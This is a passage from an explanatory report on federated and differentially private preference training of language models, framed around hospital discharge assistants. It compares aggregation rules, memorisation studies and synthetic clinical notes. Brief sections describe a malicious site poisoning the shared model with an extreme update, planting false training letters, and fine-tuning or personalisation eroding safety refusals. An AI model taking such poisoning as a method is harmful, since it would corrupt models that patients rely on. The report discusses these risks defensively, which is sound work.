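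Fan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small, early language model, by dividing 50,000 film reviews among five simulated sites. The model was trained to write positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier replacing human feedback. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. After about 1,500 samples, federated training reached a slightly higher reward than pooled training. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the experiment was a single run with automatic scoring, and all the reviews came from one public collection.

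The mathematical result may matter more to hospitals. Fan and colleagues derived a limit on how far the shared model can fall short of the best possible one, under assumptions that include a strong one about the shape of the reward. One part of this limit shrinks with more rounds and another with more sites. The last part grows with the weight sites give their own feedback. More rounds or sites do not reduce it, so adding hospitals to the group would not by itself resolve their disagreements.

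### Ways of combining scores

A server can combine scores for the model's answers instead of combining model weights. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares four ways to do this. The server sends the model's answers to every group, and each group scores them with a small local model of its members' preferences. The server turns those scores into one reward and uses it for reinforcement learning.

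It can take the lowest score, the highest or the average. The researchers added an adaptive rule, which gives more influence to groups that the model has served badly:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}, \qquad R = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

Here *h*_g is group *g*'s past score, α_g is its influence, *r*_g is its score for the current answer, *N* is the number of groups and *R* is the final reward. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server uses a plain average.

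To apply these rules to the three hospitals, suppose the large and medium hospitals both give the complete draft 0.9 and the referral 0.5, while the small hospital gives the draft 0.1 and the referral 0.8. The model has previously scored 0.7 at the first two hospitals and 0.4 at the small one. The small hospital now gets 91% of the influence.

| Rule | Complete draft | Referral | Draft that training favours |
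|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 | Referral |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.80 | Complete draft |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 | Complete draft |
| Adaptive | 0.06 | 0.32 | Referral |

The experiment used countries in a Pew Research Center public opinion survey as the groups. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had to predict how each country's respondents would rank the possible answers. With the adaptive rule, its average agreement with the countries' rankings was 0.58, compared with 0.38 for a model fine-tuned on the overall average. A fairness index, which reaches 1 when every group's score is the same, rose from 0.89 to 0.92. Using the lowest score did not always help the worst-served country. On a stricter measure that required the exact ranking, that country scored 0.28 under the lowest-score rule and 0.31 under the adaptive rule.

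The index measures equality, so an assistant that served all three hospitals equally badly would get a perfect fairness score. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that countries may agree more on these survey questions than groups would in other settings. A hospital may score the assistant low because it has higher standards, different patients or a faulty scoring model, and the adaptive rule gives it more influence whatever the reason.

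### A different model for each site

If hospitals disagree for good reasons, they may not need identical models. Several methods from 2026 share part of the training and leave the rest to each site. *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) personalises federated DPO because the ordinary form performs much worse when the sites' preferences differ. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) averages a shared base model in each round, while each site keeps a private adapter. Its training came closer to a stable solution than ordinary FedDPO did, but its loss and accuracy at predicting each site's preferences were only competitive.

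*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents FedVPA-GP, which adapts a shared selector to each site's preferences. Each site summarises its preferences in a short list of numbers, which the selector receives as an extra input. These lists tend to become indistinguishable when sites have little data. To prevent this, the method lets each site learn from sites with similar preferences and pushes the lists of opposed groups apart.

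They tested it on the public hh-rlhf dataset, giving half the simulated sites only pairs about helpfulness and the other half only pairs about harmlessness. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with those of an unchanged model.

| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Helpfulness, 10 sites | Harmlessness, 10 sites | Helpfulness, 100 sites | Harmlessness, 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
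| FedDPO | 52% | 83% | 41% | 75% |
| FedBiscuit | 52% | 82% | 43% | 76% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73% | 96% | 60% | 92% |

In a separate test, the method worked nearly as well for sites that had not taken part in training. The set-up favoured the method because the sites fell into two groups and the researchers had configured it to look for two. Real hospitals may not divide so clearly, since they may agree about blood pressure tablets but disagree about when to refer a confused patient.

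Personalisation can also remove a safeguard. If the clinicians at a busy hospital always choose the finished draft, a personalised assistant will learn to refer fewer cases, and the other hospitals' caution will affect it less. Koo and colleagues warn that strong personalisation could reinforce users' harmful biases. According to Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, enforcing safety limits at every site is an open problem when each has its own adapter.

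*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) tested whether a site would do better to train alone, which the comparisons above do not show. It used 15 simulated sites, each with 20 examples from the public UltraFeedback dataset, to train a small component that adjusts the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The main measure, hypervolume, is higher when a method does well across several goals and the trade-offs between them. Hypervolume was 0.728 when each site trained alone and 0.820 when sites started from a component they had trained together.

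The full method, APO, first groups sites by the goals on which they are doing worst. In a larger comparison with the same model and dataset, it scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.74 for plain federated averaging. Each site had only twenty examples, and collaboration should help most when data is that scarce. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a hospital like Erlangen, which had 14,479 letters, would gain.

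### Tests with clinical notes

Differences between hospitals are a good reason to train together. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a model that one hospital had fine-tuned to predict admissions. Its accuracy fell by more than 20% on patients from elsewhere. They trained adapters for two 8-billion-parameter models on clinical notes from several institutions, so that the models could find medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs and identify how they were related. This fine-tuning used known correct answers, so it does not test how well preferences from different institutions can be combined.

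Their better method, Fed-MedLoRA+, allows for differences between sites when it combines the adapters. With two sites, its F1 score for finding medical terms in one set of notes was 0.850, against 0.856 for pooled training. With three sites, the gap on the same notes grew, with scores of 0.803 and 0.840. For identifying relations between terms, federated training scored 0.860 and single-site training 0.648. But the single-site figure averages the models trained at each site, including those trained on notes from a different site than the test notes, so a hospital that tested its own model on its own patients would probably see a smaller gain from federated training.

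The notes were real, but most came from existing research collections. The team appears to have simulated the sites instead of connecting hospitals' computers. The team also tested how a new hospital might join, using 291 sentences from the de-identified records of four patients at Yale New Haven Health. Fed-MedLoRA+ again performed best, but four patients are too few to represent a hospital.

*Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) shows why researchers simulate federated training. The team had earlier trained a language model on more than 300,000 emergency notes from one French hospital, but legal and privacy constraints prevented them from extending the training to other hospitals. So they studied federated training by dividing a public collection of clinical notes among 20 simulated sites.

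The table compares the main experiments. A dash means that the main results include no such comparison.

| Method | Model size | Sites | Data | Federated against pooled training | Federated against local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO with reference updates | 16 million | 5, simulated | Public preference pairs | Loss 0.62 against 0.42 (lower is better) | – |
| FedBis and FedBiscuit | 2 and 7 billion | 53 and 200, simulated | Public Reddit data | – | – |
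| FedRLHF | GPT-2 | 5, simulated | Public film reviews | Slightly higher reward in one run | – |
| Adaptive aggregation | 2 billion | Countries, simulated | Public opinion survey | – | – |
| FedVPA-GP | 0.5 and 2 billion | 10 to 100, simulated | Public preference pairs | – | – |
| APO | 3 billion | 15, simulated | Public preference data | – | Hypervolume 0.820 against 0.728 for a shared starting point |
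| Fed-MedLoRA+ | 8 billion | 2 to 10, apparently simulated | Clinical notes | F1 0.850 against 0.856 for terms | F1 0.860 against 0.648 for relations |

All the preference experiments in the table divided public datasets among simulated sites, and none used records from a hospital or school. They show that the methods can work on a computer cluster, but not whether several hospitals could keep their software compatible, agree on what counts as a good discharge letter, or notice when one of them had exported the wrong files.

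### Is distributed alignment necessary?

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar nonetheless argued in November 2026 that distributed alignment is now essential. Besides their objections about privacy and representation, they say central systems are fragile and hard to scale. They write that a rural hospital in Kenya could contribute its own preferences to a shared model while keeping control of its data.

Even if that hospital took part, it might have little influence. The paper uses a size-weighted average, so a hospital with 1% of the pairs gets 1% of the weight. The paper criticises central alignment for favouring majority preferences, but acknowledges that ordinary federated averaging can do the same and suggests personalised models as one answer.

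They argue that the approach is "architecturally compliant" because preference data never leaves the site. That argument holds for the transfer of raw records, but they also cite the GDPR's rule against reusing data for a new purpose, which applies wherever the training takes place. A hospital therefore still needs a lawful purpose to train on its own notes. The model changes it sends out may also count as personal data, which is why Jiang, Liu and Sarkar want to add differential privacy. Contracts such as the teachers' union standard still apply.

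The paper acknowledges that compliance depends on the details of the system and on how each country interprets its laws. It also says that removing the server, as its most decentralised design does, may leave a network of anonymous sites without the identifiable deployer that the EU's AI Act requires. It suggests a small group of auditing institutions as a compromise. Federated training can therefore make a lawful project easier to arrange, but it doesn't change whether a particular use of records is legal.

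The argument that training across sites is more robust is that one attack on a central dataset can corrupt every product trained on it, whereas a malicious site controls only its own contribution. But the server mixes that contribution into the model that everyone receives. In the earlier example, the small hospital has a 10% share and lowers the weight by 0.8. If an attacker at that hospital sent −8 instead, the size-weighted average would fall from +0.07 to −0.65. The server could limit the size of each change, or use the median of the three hospitals' changes, which is +0.1. The median would stop the attacker, but it would also ignore the small hospital when its −0.8 was an honest response to frail patients.

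Jiang, Liu and Sarkar admit that no existing method can reliably tell an attacker from an honest site with unusual preferences. None of their experiments included an attacker, so they did not test their claim that distributed systems degrade gracefully under attack. Spreading the data across sites does protect against the theft or loss of one central archive. Protecting the model is harder, and secure aggregation would make a harmful change more difficult to find because it hides each site's individual change from the server.

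Using the word "essential" also assumes that the only alternative is to collect the data centrally. A hospital could instead write rules, train its own adapter or do both, and the experiments did not compare federated training with a site working alone. The large hospital in the example, with 6,000 pairs of its own, might gain little from joining. The small one has more to gain from the others' data, but under size weighting it would receive an assistant trained toward the opposite of what its clinicians chose.

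## What does differential privacy protect, and what does it cost?

Federated training keeps each hospital's records on its own computers, but the model updates the hospital sends out and the finished model both depend on those records. Someone who obtains the updates or the model may be able to learn what some of the records contained. Differential privacy limits how much they can learn by adding random noise, which also makes it harder for the model to learn, especially from unusual cases.

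### What models and updates reveal

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained names and dates. After training, the model's first suggestion was right for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%. But it also reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information from the training records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 places.

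De-identifying the records first would have removed most of these details, but not everything sensitive. In 200 outputs that clearly overlapped with the original records, the researchers found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, and another 98 details that fall outside the usual definition of identifying information, such as alcohol abuse or a death in the family. The researchers could check each output against the original records, so a stranger would learn less than these counts suggest.

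Stopping the training earlier would not have solved the problem, because memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while the diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Later training may not erase memorised material either. In a separate test on medical texts, up to 87% of what a model had memorised survived further fine-tuning.

A model can be right about a patient without having memorised her record. It might predict kidney trouble in a 74-year-old woman who takes ramipril and ibuprofen because it has learned what those drugs do. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this useful generalisation about a population from harmful leakage about individual patients.

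Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained a model on the coded medical histories of 228,508 patients and gave each patient a random label, A or B, which the model could recover only from memory. It scored 54.9% for patients in the training set and 50%, the same as guessing, for others. It was no more likely to reveal depression in patients it had trained on than in others.

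That is reassuring, but the model had only 50 million parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more. When the researchers deliberately overtrained the same kind of model on 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly. Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters on a few thousand hospital letters is closer to the Yale experiment than to the reassuring one.

The changes that sites send out in federated training can reveal more than the finished model, because each change depends on fewer records. Since 2019, researchers have reconstructed short training texts from such changes in laboratory tests, most easily when only a few examples contributed. Jiang and colleagues show that preference pairs can also reveal a clinician's judgment. Anyone who knows the prompt and both answers, and sees the change from that single pair, can tell which answer the clinician preferred, because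 the opposite choice would reverse the change's direction. Secure aggregation hides the individual changes, but it does not hide what the finished model has memorised.

### What the guarantee promises

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training procedure on datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if no possible result is much more likely in one run than in the other:

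$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

*M* is the training procedure, including its random noise. *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ only in that one has an extra record, such as the woman's. *O* is any set of possible outputs of *M*, such as all the models that would reproduce her kidney result. The inequality must hold for every choice of *O* and every such pair of datasets, whichever of the two has the extra record.

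The privacy budget ε sets the largest ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small chance that the ratio is larger. δ has to be well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full from a dataset of 10,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.0001.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's record was in the training data. The table, which ignores δ, shows how certain the attacker could become after studying the model.

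| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Attacker's belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Researchers often train language models with ε as high as 8. The formal guarantee is weak at that level, although known attacks usually reveal much less than it allows.

The guarantee covers only what one record adds. If the model learns from thousands of other records that ramipril and ibuprofen can strain failing kidneys, it may infer something true about the woman whether or not her record is in the dataset. A hospital wants the model to generalise in this way.

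After a hospital trains a model with differential privacy, it can do anything with the model without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as it does not go back to the records. Each new use of the records adds to the total ε.

### Training with noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of the step-by-step process that trains most neural networks. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to adapters. Their data describes 101,766 stays in American hospitals by people with diabetes, which they turned from tables into paragraphs. Each step of training works as follows:

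1. The computer picks a random batch of records and calculates each record's gradient, the change to the weights that would best fit that record.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, *C*. This is called clipping, and it caps the influence of every record.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and uses the result to change the weights.
4. An accounting program updates the total privacy cost, and training stops when the budget runs out.

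The average gradient for a batch of *m* records is then

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\,\min\!\big(1,\tfrac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\big)+z\Big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)$$

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of record *i*, ‖*g*ᵢ‖ is its length, *z* is the noise and σ sets how much noise there is.

With *C* and σ both equal to 1, the noise added to the sum of the clipped gradients has a typical size of 1 for each weight. Dividing by the batch size reduces it to 0.001 for a batch of 1,000 records, but only to 0.02 for a batch of 50. Every weight receives its own noise, so the combined noise is much larger. For an adapter with 80,000 weights, it has a length of about 0.28 with the large batch and 5.7 with the small one, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Training can still work because the noise partly cancels out over many steps while the useful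 signal builds up. Training an adapter instead of the full model also helps because fewer weights receive noise.

A small hospital cannot fix this by choosing a bigger batch. If it has 2,000 letters, a batch of 1,000 uses half of them at every step, and each use weakens the privacy guarantee. With a million letters, the same batch size would use each letter only about once every thousand steps.

This gives small hospitals a reason to train together. Twenty hospitals that contribute 50 records each make a batch of 1,000. But if they do not trust the server and each adds the full amount of noise before sending its change, the averaged change has noise of about 0.0045 instead of 0.001. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add a smaller share of the noise because the server sees only the total, but the hospitals must trust one another to add their shares.

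Someone also has to choose *C* and σ, and every trial run on private records uses some of the privacy budget. Khadangi and colleagues trained a second system to adjust both settings during training. Models of up to 7 billion parameters trained this way predicted text about 5% better on average than those trained with seven other private methods on the same budget. But the second system uses each batch's loss and gradient sizes from before the noise is added, and the accounting formula covers only the noisy gradients, so a hospital should ask an expert to confirm that the stated ε still holds.

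### One patient, many records

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. In the diabetes data, a record is a single hospital stay. If ε is 1 for each stay, it is 10 for a patient with ten stays, and the largest ratio rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. The patients with the most stays therefore get the weakest guarantee, although they are often the sickest and have the most sensitive information to protect.

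A hospital can protect whole patients by keeping only one record per patient or by clipping each patient's combined contribution. The first option discards much of the history that shows how a frail person declines. The second keeps that history but allows a patient with thirty stays no more influence than a patient with one. Neither method protects a patient who has also been treated at other hospitals in the federation, because each hospital can limit only its own records.

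Preference data raises the same question about the people who judge the answers. A privacy guarantee for each separate pair does little to protect the cautious doctor who judged all 1,000 pairs at the small hospital, because the judgments together reveal how that doctor thinks. Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of one person's judgments to future work.

One person's records also describe other people. The girl who told the school tutor that her stepfather had locked her out may have a brother who uses the same tutor. If he writes about that evening, his messages could reveal what happened to her even if everything she types is protected.

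### Protecting only the judgment

DP-SGD works badly with DPO. Jiang and colleagues used the two together to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the public hh-rlhf preference pairs, with a very weak privacy guarantee of ε = 16. The loss on test pairs fell from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 0.62. The privately trained model ranked 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO, and took six times as long to train.

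Jiang, Liu and Sarkar suggest that the problem comes from the form of the loss. A DPO gradient is the difference between two gradients, one for each answer, which leaves a weaker signal than ordinary fine-tuning. Noise can overwhelm that signal early in training, when the model does not yet distinguish between the two answers. They conjecture that halving ε would require about four times as many preference pairs.

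Jiang and colleagues' own method, PrivDPO, needs much less noise because it treats the prompt and both answers as public and protects only the judgment. The text of a pair fixes the line along which training on that pair moves the model's weights, and the judgment determines only the direction and distance along that line. If the clinician preferred the referral, the movement is proportional to ψ, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the model still favours the complete draft. If the clinician had preferred the complete draft, the movement would be proportional to ψ − 1, which is negative and so moves the weights the other way.

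PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two random values:

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\\[8pt]\psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At the start of training ψ is 0.5. With ε = 1, the pair about the woman's discharge has a 73% chance of pushing the model towards the referral with a strength of 1.08, and a 27% chance of pushing it equally hard towards the complete draft. If the clinician had preferred the other draft, these probabilities would be swapped, so an observer who sees one push cannot be sure which draft the clinician preferred. The average push is still 0.5, the same as in ordinary DPO, and the errors tend to cancel over many pairs.

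A simpler method flips some of the judgments before training. With ε = 1, it keeps the true judgment 73% of the time and reverses it otherwise. In the same example, the average push is only 0.23, less than half the correct size. The average push reaches zero once the model has a 73% probability of agreeing with the clinician, so the model stops learning from the pair, however many similar pairs there are. One advantage of flipping is that a wary clinician can do it before anyone else sees the judgment, whereas PrivDPO needs the true judgment during training.

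Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen models of four sizes, with ε = 0.5. The figures are the share of test pairs that the trained model ranked in the same order as the human judge.

| Model size | Flipped judgments | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% |

Ordinary DPO scored 64.8% on the smallest model, and PrivDPO scored within about one percentage point of that at ε = 1. Most of the results come from a single run, and scores varied by around one percentage point between runs, so the difference at 3 billion parameters may be chance. An attack designed to guess the training judgments gained almost 10 percentage points against ordinary DPO and almost nothing against PrivDPO.

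The experiments averaged out the noise over about 160,000 pairs. If a hospital had only 1,000 pairs, about 270 of them would push the model the wrong way at ε = 1. The hospital could not compensate by training on the pairs repeatedly, because the guarantee covers one pass and a second would double ε. It must also avoid fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, since that would reveal the judgments. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune on both answers equally.

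PrivDPO does not protect the woman's discharge notes, because nothing in it stops the model from memorising her drugs and blood results. Jiang and colleagues state that the method is insufficient when prompts are sensitive. A hospital could still use it by asking clinicians to judge drafts about invented patients. The clinicians' opinions would then be the only private part, and an outside auditor could read all the text.

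### A private judge for public answers

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the prompt, the answers and the judgment together. In its example, a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease asks about changing medication. The prompt contains no name, but the combination of details might identify the person.

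One approach applies differential privacy only to a reward model. It freezes a public language model and uses DP-SGD to train one small scoring layer on top. Each preference pair's gradient then has a known maximum length, so the clipping limit can be set at that length and clipping distorts very little. With DPO, gradients can be arbitrarily long, so clipping may distort many of them.

To answer a new question, the public model generates several candidate answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The hospital can repeat this any number of times without using more of the privacy budget, because selecting an answer doesn't use the training records again.

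Cho and Sun trained the scoring layer on 32,000 pairs from hh-rlhf. It ranked 58.9% of test pairs correctly at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that added noise while training the language model itself reached about 52% and 53%, barely better than guessing. The comparison is uneven because it uses reward scores for the scoring layer and answer probabilities for the other two methods. The larger privacy budget improved the scoring layer's accuracy only slightly, which suggests that noise was not the main limit. A single layer on a frozen model with 2 billion parameters may have little more to learn from these pairs.

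More data should help considerably. In Cho and Sun's analysis, doubling the number of pairs halves the ordinary statistical error and cuts the error caused by privacy to a quarter. The analysis assumes that people's preferences follow a simple formula based on the frozen model's features, which may not be true of clinical judgment.

The method can only select from answers that the public model generates. In one example, a user asked for a company founder's phone number. With two or four candidates, the system returned an invented number, and with eight or more it declined. A discharge assistant built this way would refer the woman to a clinician only if the public model generated a referral as one of the candidates.

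### Adding noise to each answer

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) starts with a reward model already trained on private data without protection, and adds noise when the system chooses an answer. In the paper's first method, PrivBoN, the language model writes several candidate answers and the reward model scores them. The system then adds random noise to each score and returns the answer with the highest noisy score. The scale of the noise is proportional to the most that one person's data could change any score, divided by ε.

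The noise also helps prevent a system from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, which often happens when it chooses among thousands of candidates. In a test on school mathematics with 4,096 candidates and a weak reward model, ordinary selection made the answers 5.2% less accurate than no selection. PrivBoN made them 0.3% more accurate, and a second method, PrivITP, made them 0.8% more accurate. With a stronger reward model, ordinary selection improved accuracy by 7.6% and PrivITP by 7.5%, so the noise barely reduced accuracy.

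But every answer uses some of the privacy budget, as it does with private examples in a prompt. In an example from Jain and colleagues, privacy does not reduce quality as long as ε is at least about 0.8 for each answer. At that rate, a ward would soon use up any strict total. PrivITP uses less of the budget by considering candidates one at a time and, when it accepts one, counting only those it has considered so far. This allowed about three times as many answers from the same total.

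The guarantee also relies on knowing how much one person's data could change a score, which is hard to determine for a large neural network. The tests covered mathematics and chemistry, so they provide no evidence about medical advice or when a model should defer.

| Method | What it protects | Where the noise goes | When the budget is spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with DPO | Prompt, answers and judgment | Every change to the weights | At each training step |
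| Flipped judgments | Judgment only | The recorded choice | Once, before training |
| PrivDPO | Judgment only | Each pair's push on the model | At each pass through the pairs |
| Private reward model | Prompt, answers and judgment | Training of the scoring layer | During training only |
| PrivBoN and PrivITP | The reward model's training data | The choice between candidates | With every answer |

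The private reward model is the most suitable of these for a hospital whose prompts contain patients' notes, because it protects the notes and its drawbacks do not grow as the ward gets busier.

### Harmful records and rare ones

Suppose training without a certain letter has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends ibuprofen to patients with failing kidneys. If ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, so someone who slips one false letter into the hospital's files gains little. The protection weakens quickly with more false letters. Three could raise the chance to 20%, and with five the guarantee sets effectively no limit.

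The same arithmetic applies to a record that the model ought to learn from. Only one preference pair might describe a patient like the frail man whose creatinine looks normal because he has so little muscle. If a model trained without that pair would refer such a patient to a doctor 1% of the time, a model trained with it would do so at most 2.7% of the time. Because the case is unlike the rest of the training data, it is also likely to produce a large gradient, which clipping will shorten.

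A better algorithm cannot avoid this. Cho and Sun prove a lower limit on the error of every differentially private method by comparing two imaginary worlds that differ only in the right answer to one rare situation. An algorithm can distinguish the worlds only by using the few examples of that situation, and differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect its output.

The hospital can teach the model such cases separately, using a written rule or invented examples that it trains on without added noise. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if a clinician writes the rule or examples from general medical knowledge. If a real frail man prompted the clinician to invent a similar one, the guarantee no longer covers the real man.

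Differential privacy also makes it harder to trace a fault by deleting a suspicious letter and retraining the model. With a small ε, removing any single letter should make little difference, so this test will rarely show which letter caused the fault. It can still work on a large batch of bad letters, such as those from a faulty export.

Differential privacy also makes it harder to confirm how the hospital trained the model. An auditor cannot determine ε from the finished weights and has to trust the code, the settings and the privacy accounting. To repeat the training exactly, the auditor would need the random numbers used to generate the noise. But anyone who has those numbers can subtract the noise from the updates, so the hospital must keep them secret or destroy them. A test with planted labels, like that of Stibbe and colleagues, can reveal a broken privacy guarantee, but passing it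 does not prove that the guarantee holds.

Differential privacy makes a model trained on a hospital's records safer to share with outsiders. The outsiders still have no records to read unless the hospital also releases synthetic ones made under a similar privacy limit. Differential privacy does not by itself stop the hospital's own staff from reading the real records.

### Minority groups and safety behaviour

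If rare cases lose influence, small groups of patients may too. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for groups with few training examples. Their privately trained model for guessing gender from photographs was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones. In 2021, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues studied models that classify X-rays and predict deaths in hospital, and found that large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the private models' predictions.

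Those experiments used classifiers, and there is little comparable evidence for language models that learn from preferences. The main results for PrivDPO and for Cho and Sun's reward model are averages over whole test sets. If the average is 59%, the figure could still be much lower for patients who speak little English or for pupils with a disability. A hospital can measure this on its own records by comparing how often a private and an ordinary version of the assistant refer patients from each group.

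Evidence on safety behaviour is also thin. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on the hh-rlhf dataset at ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 preferred PrivDPO's answers to those of ordinary DPO between 40% and 49% of the time, depending on which model was trained. But GPT-4.1 judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, so we can't tell from these percentages whether a model became more polite but less cautious.

Private training can also leave a model worse than before. Cho and Sun simulated a simple choice problem with 1,000 preference pairs and ε = 1. When they required the trained model to stay close to its starting point, DPO with DP-SGD did considerably worse than no training. Their own method closed more than half of the gap between the starting model and the best possible one. With a looser requirement, the two methods performed about equally well.

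None of these experiments tested whether a model still refuses dangerous requests or calls a clinician when needed. Hsiung and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and private training could lessen or worsen that effect. Clipping limits how much each record can change the model, which might preserve the developer's safety training, but the noise might damage it. A hospital that tests its assistant with and without the adapter should therefore test a privately trained adapter too, and should repeat the private training several times because the random noise makes each run produce a different model.

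## Can synthetic records stand in for real ones?

A hospital that cannot release its discharge letters could release artificial ones that resemble them. An outside developer could train the discharge assistant on these synthetic records, and anyone checking the training data could read all of it. How well this works depends on how much the model that writes the records, called the generator, learns from real patients' data. The generator may receive no private data, or it may receive only medical codes or terms, only the hospitals' scores for texts it has written, or the full records. More private data can make its notes more realistic, but the notes can also reveal more about patients.

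### Invented patients

*Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) describes 1,019 German discharge letters produced at University Hospital Cologne without any patient's record. For each letter, software first draws the patient's details from lists and public catalogues, sometimes more than 50 of them. A language model then writes the letter with placeholders for names, dates and other identifying details, and ordinary code fills them in. The team made the letters to test software that removes identifying details, which requires a record of where each one appears. Even so, after checks on 1,150 drafts, the team discarded 91 (7.9%) that might have contained unlabelled details. Most often, the model had added an unrequested age.

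This method lets the developer choose how common each kind of case is. The Cologne letters deliberately include rare illnesses and confusing cases, such as a patient who shares a name with a disease. But Lehmann and Werthebach did not aim for clinical realism, so the letters are better suited to training software that removes names than to training a discharge assistant.

A dataset from NHS England comes closer to the assistant's job. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, follow 70 invented patients, 20 of them children, through a hospital stay. GPT-4o generated the events of each stay and then a note for each event, giving 20 to 50 notes per patient. The team plans three versions. Clinicians will review Gold, Silver uses the same tested process without that review, and Bronze may use newer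 models with no further validation. Only Silver is available so far, although clinicians commented on the notes during development.

The records stop just before discharge, so a developer can ask the assistant to write the discharge advice, but the dataset has no correct answer to compare it with. The dataset may also be too easy. The team postponed an option for complicated stays, in which the first diagnosis turns out to be wrong or a treatment causes a complication. It also warns that the notes may describe average cases better than unusual ones.

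A generator can also make a condition far too common. GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy until the team began assigning allergies at their national rates. An error that large is easy to notice, but a clinician reading the notes one by one would probably not notice if confused patients appeared half as often as they should.

### Notes built from codes and terms

A hospital can give the generator a little more information, such as diagnosis codes or a description of how its doctors write. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, used this approach for medical coding, which means turning clinical notes into the standard codes that insurers require. In a secure environment, they reduced real documents to abstract descriptions of structure and style, leaving out patients' details. They then chose a diagnosis code at random,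 added others that plausibly occur with it, and had a model write a note to match. In further steps, they linked the codes to lines in the note.

Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these notes raised its F1 score from 0.18 to 0.70 for exact diagnosis codes and from 0.19 to 0.74 for procedure codes. But the test notes came from the same generator as the training notes. When clinical experts checked the codes on 100 synthetic notes about advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances, the model's score was only 0.44. It found 86% of the codes the experts had accepted, but only 32% of the codes it suggested were on the accepted list. The experts could only accept or reject codes the pipeline had proposed, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been correct codes the pipeline had missed.

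Cook and colleagues did not test the model on real notes, so part of the 0.70 result may reflect how well the model learned patterns specific to the generator. Of the three areas, the model did worst on social circumstances, which notes often imply rather than state. The school tutor would face a similar difficulty with a pupil who never says outright that something is wrong at home.

Terms taken from individual notes can identify patients even without names. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, examined a large collection of American discharge notes and found that more than half contained at least one medical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as medication, over 96% had a unique combination of terms. Their method, Term2Note, can therefore protect the terms as well as the text:

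1. Software splits each real note into up to six sections and picks out the medical terms in each.
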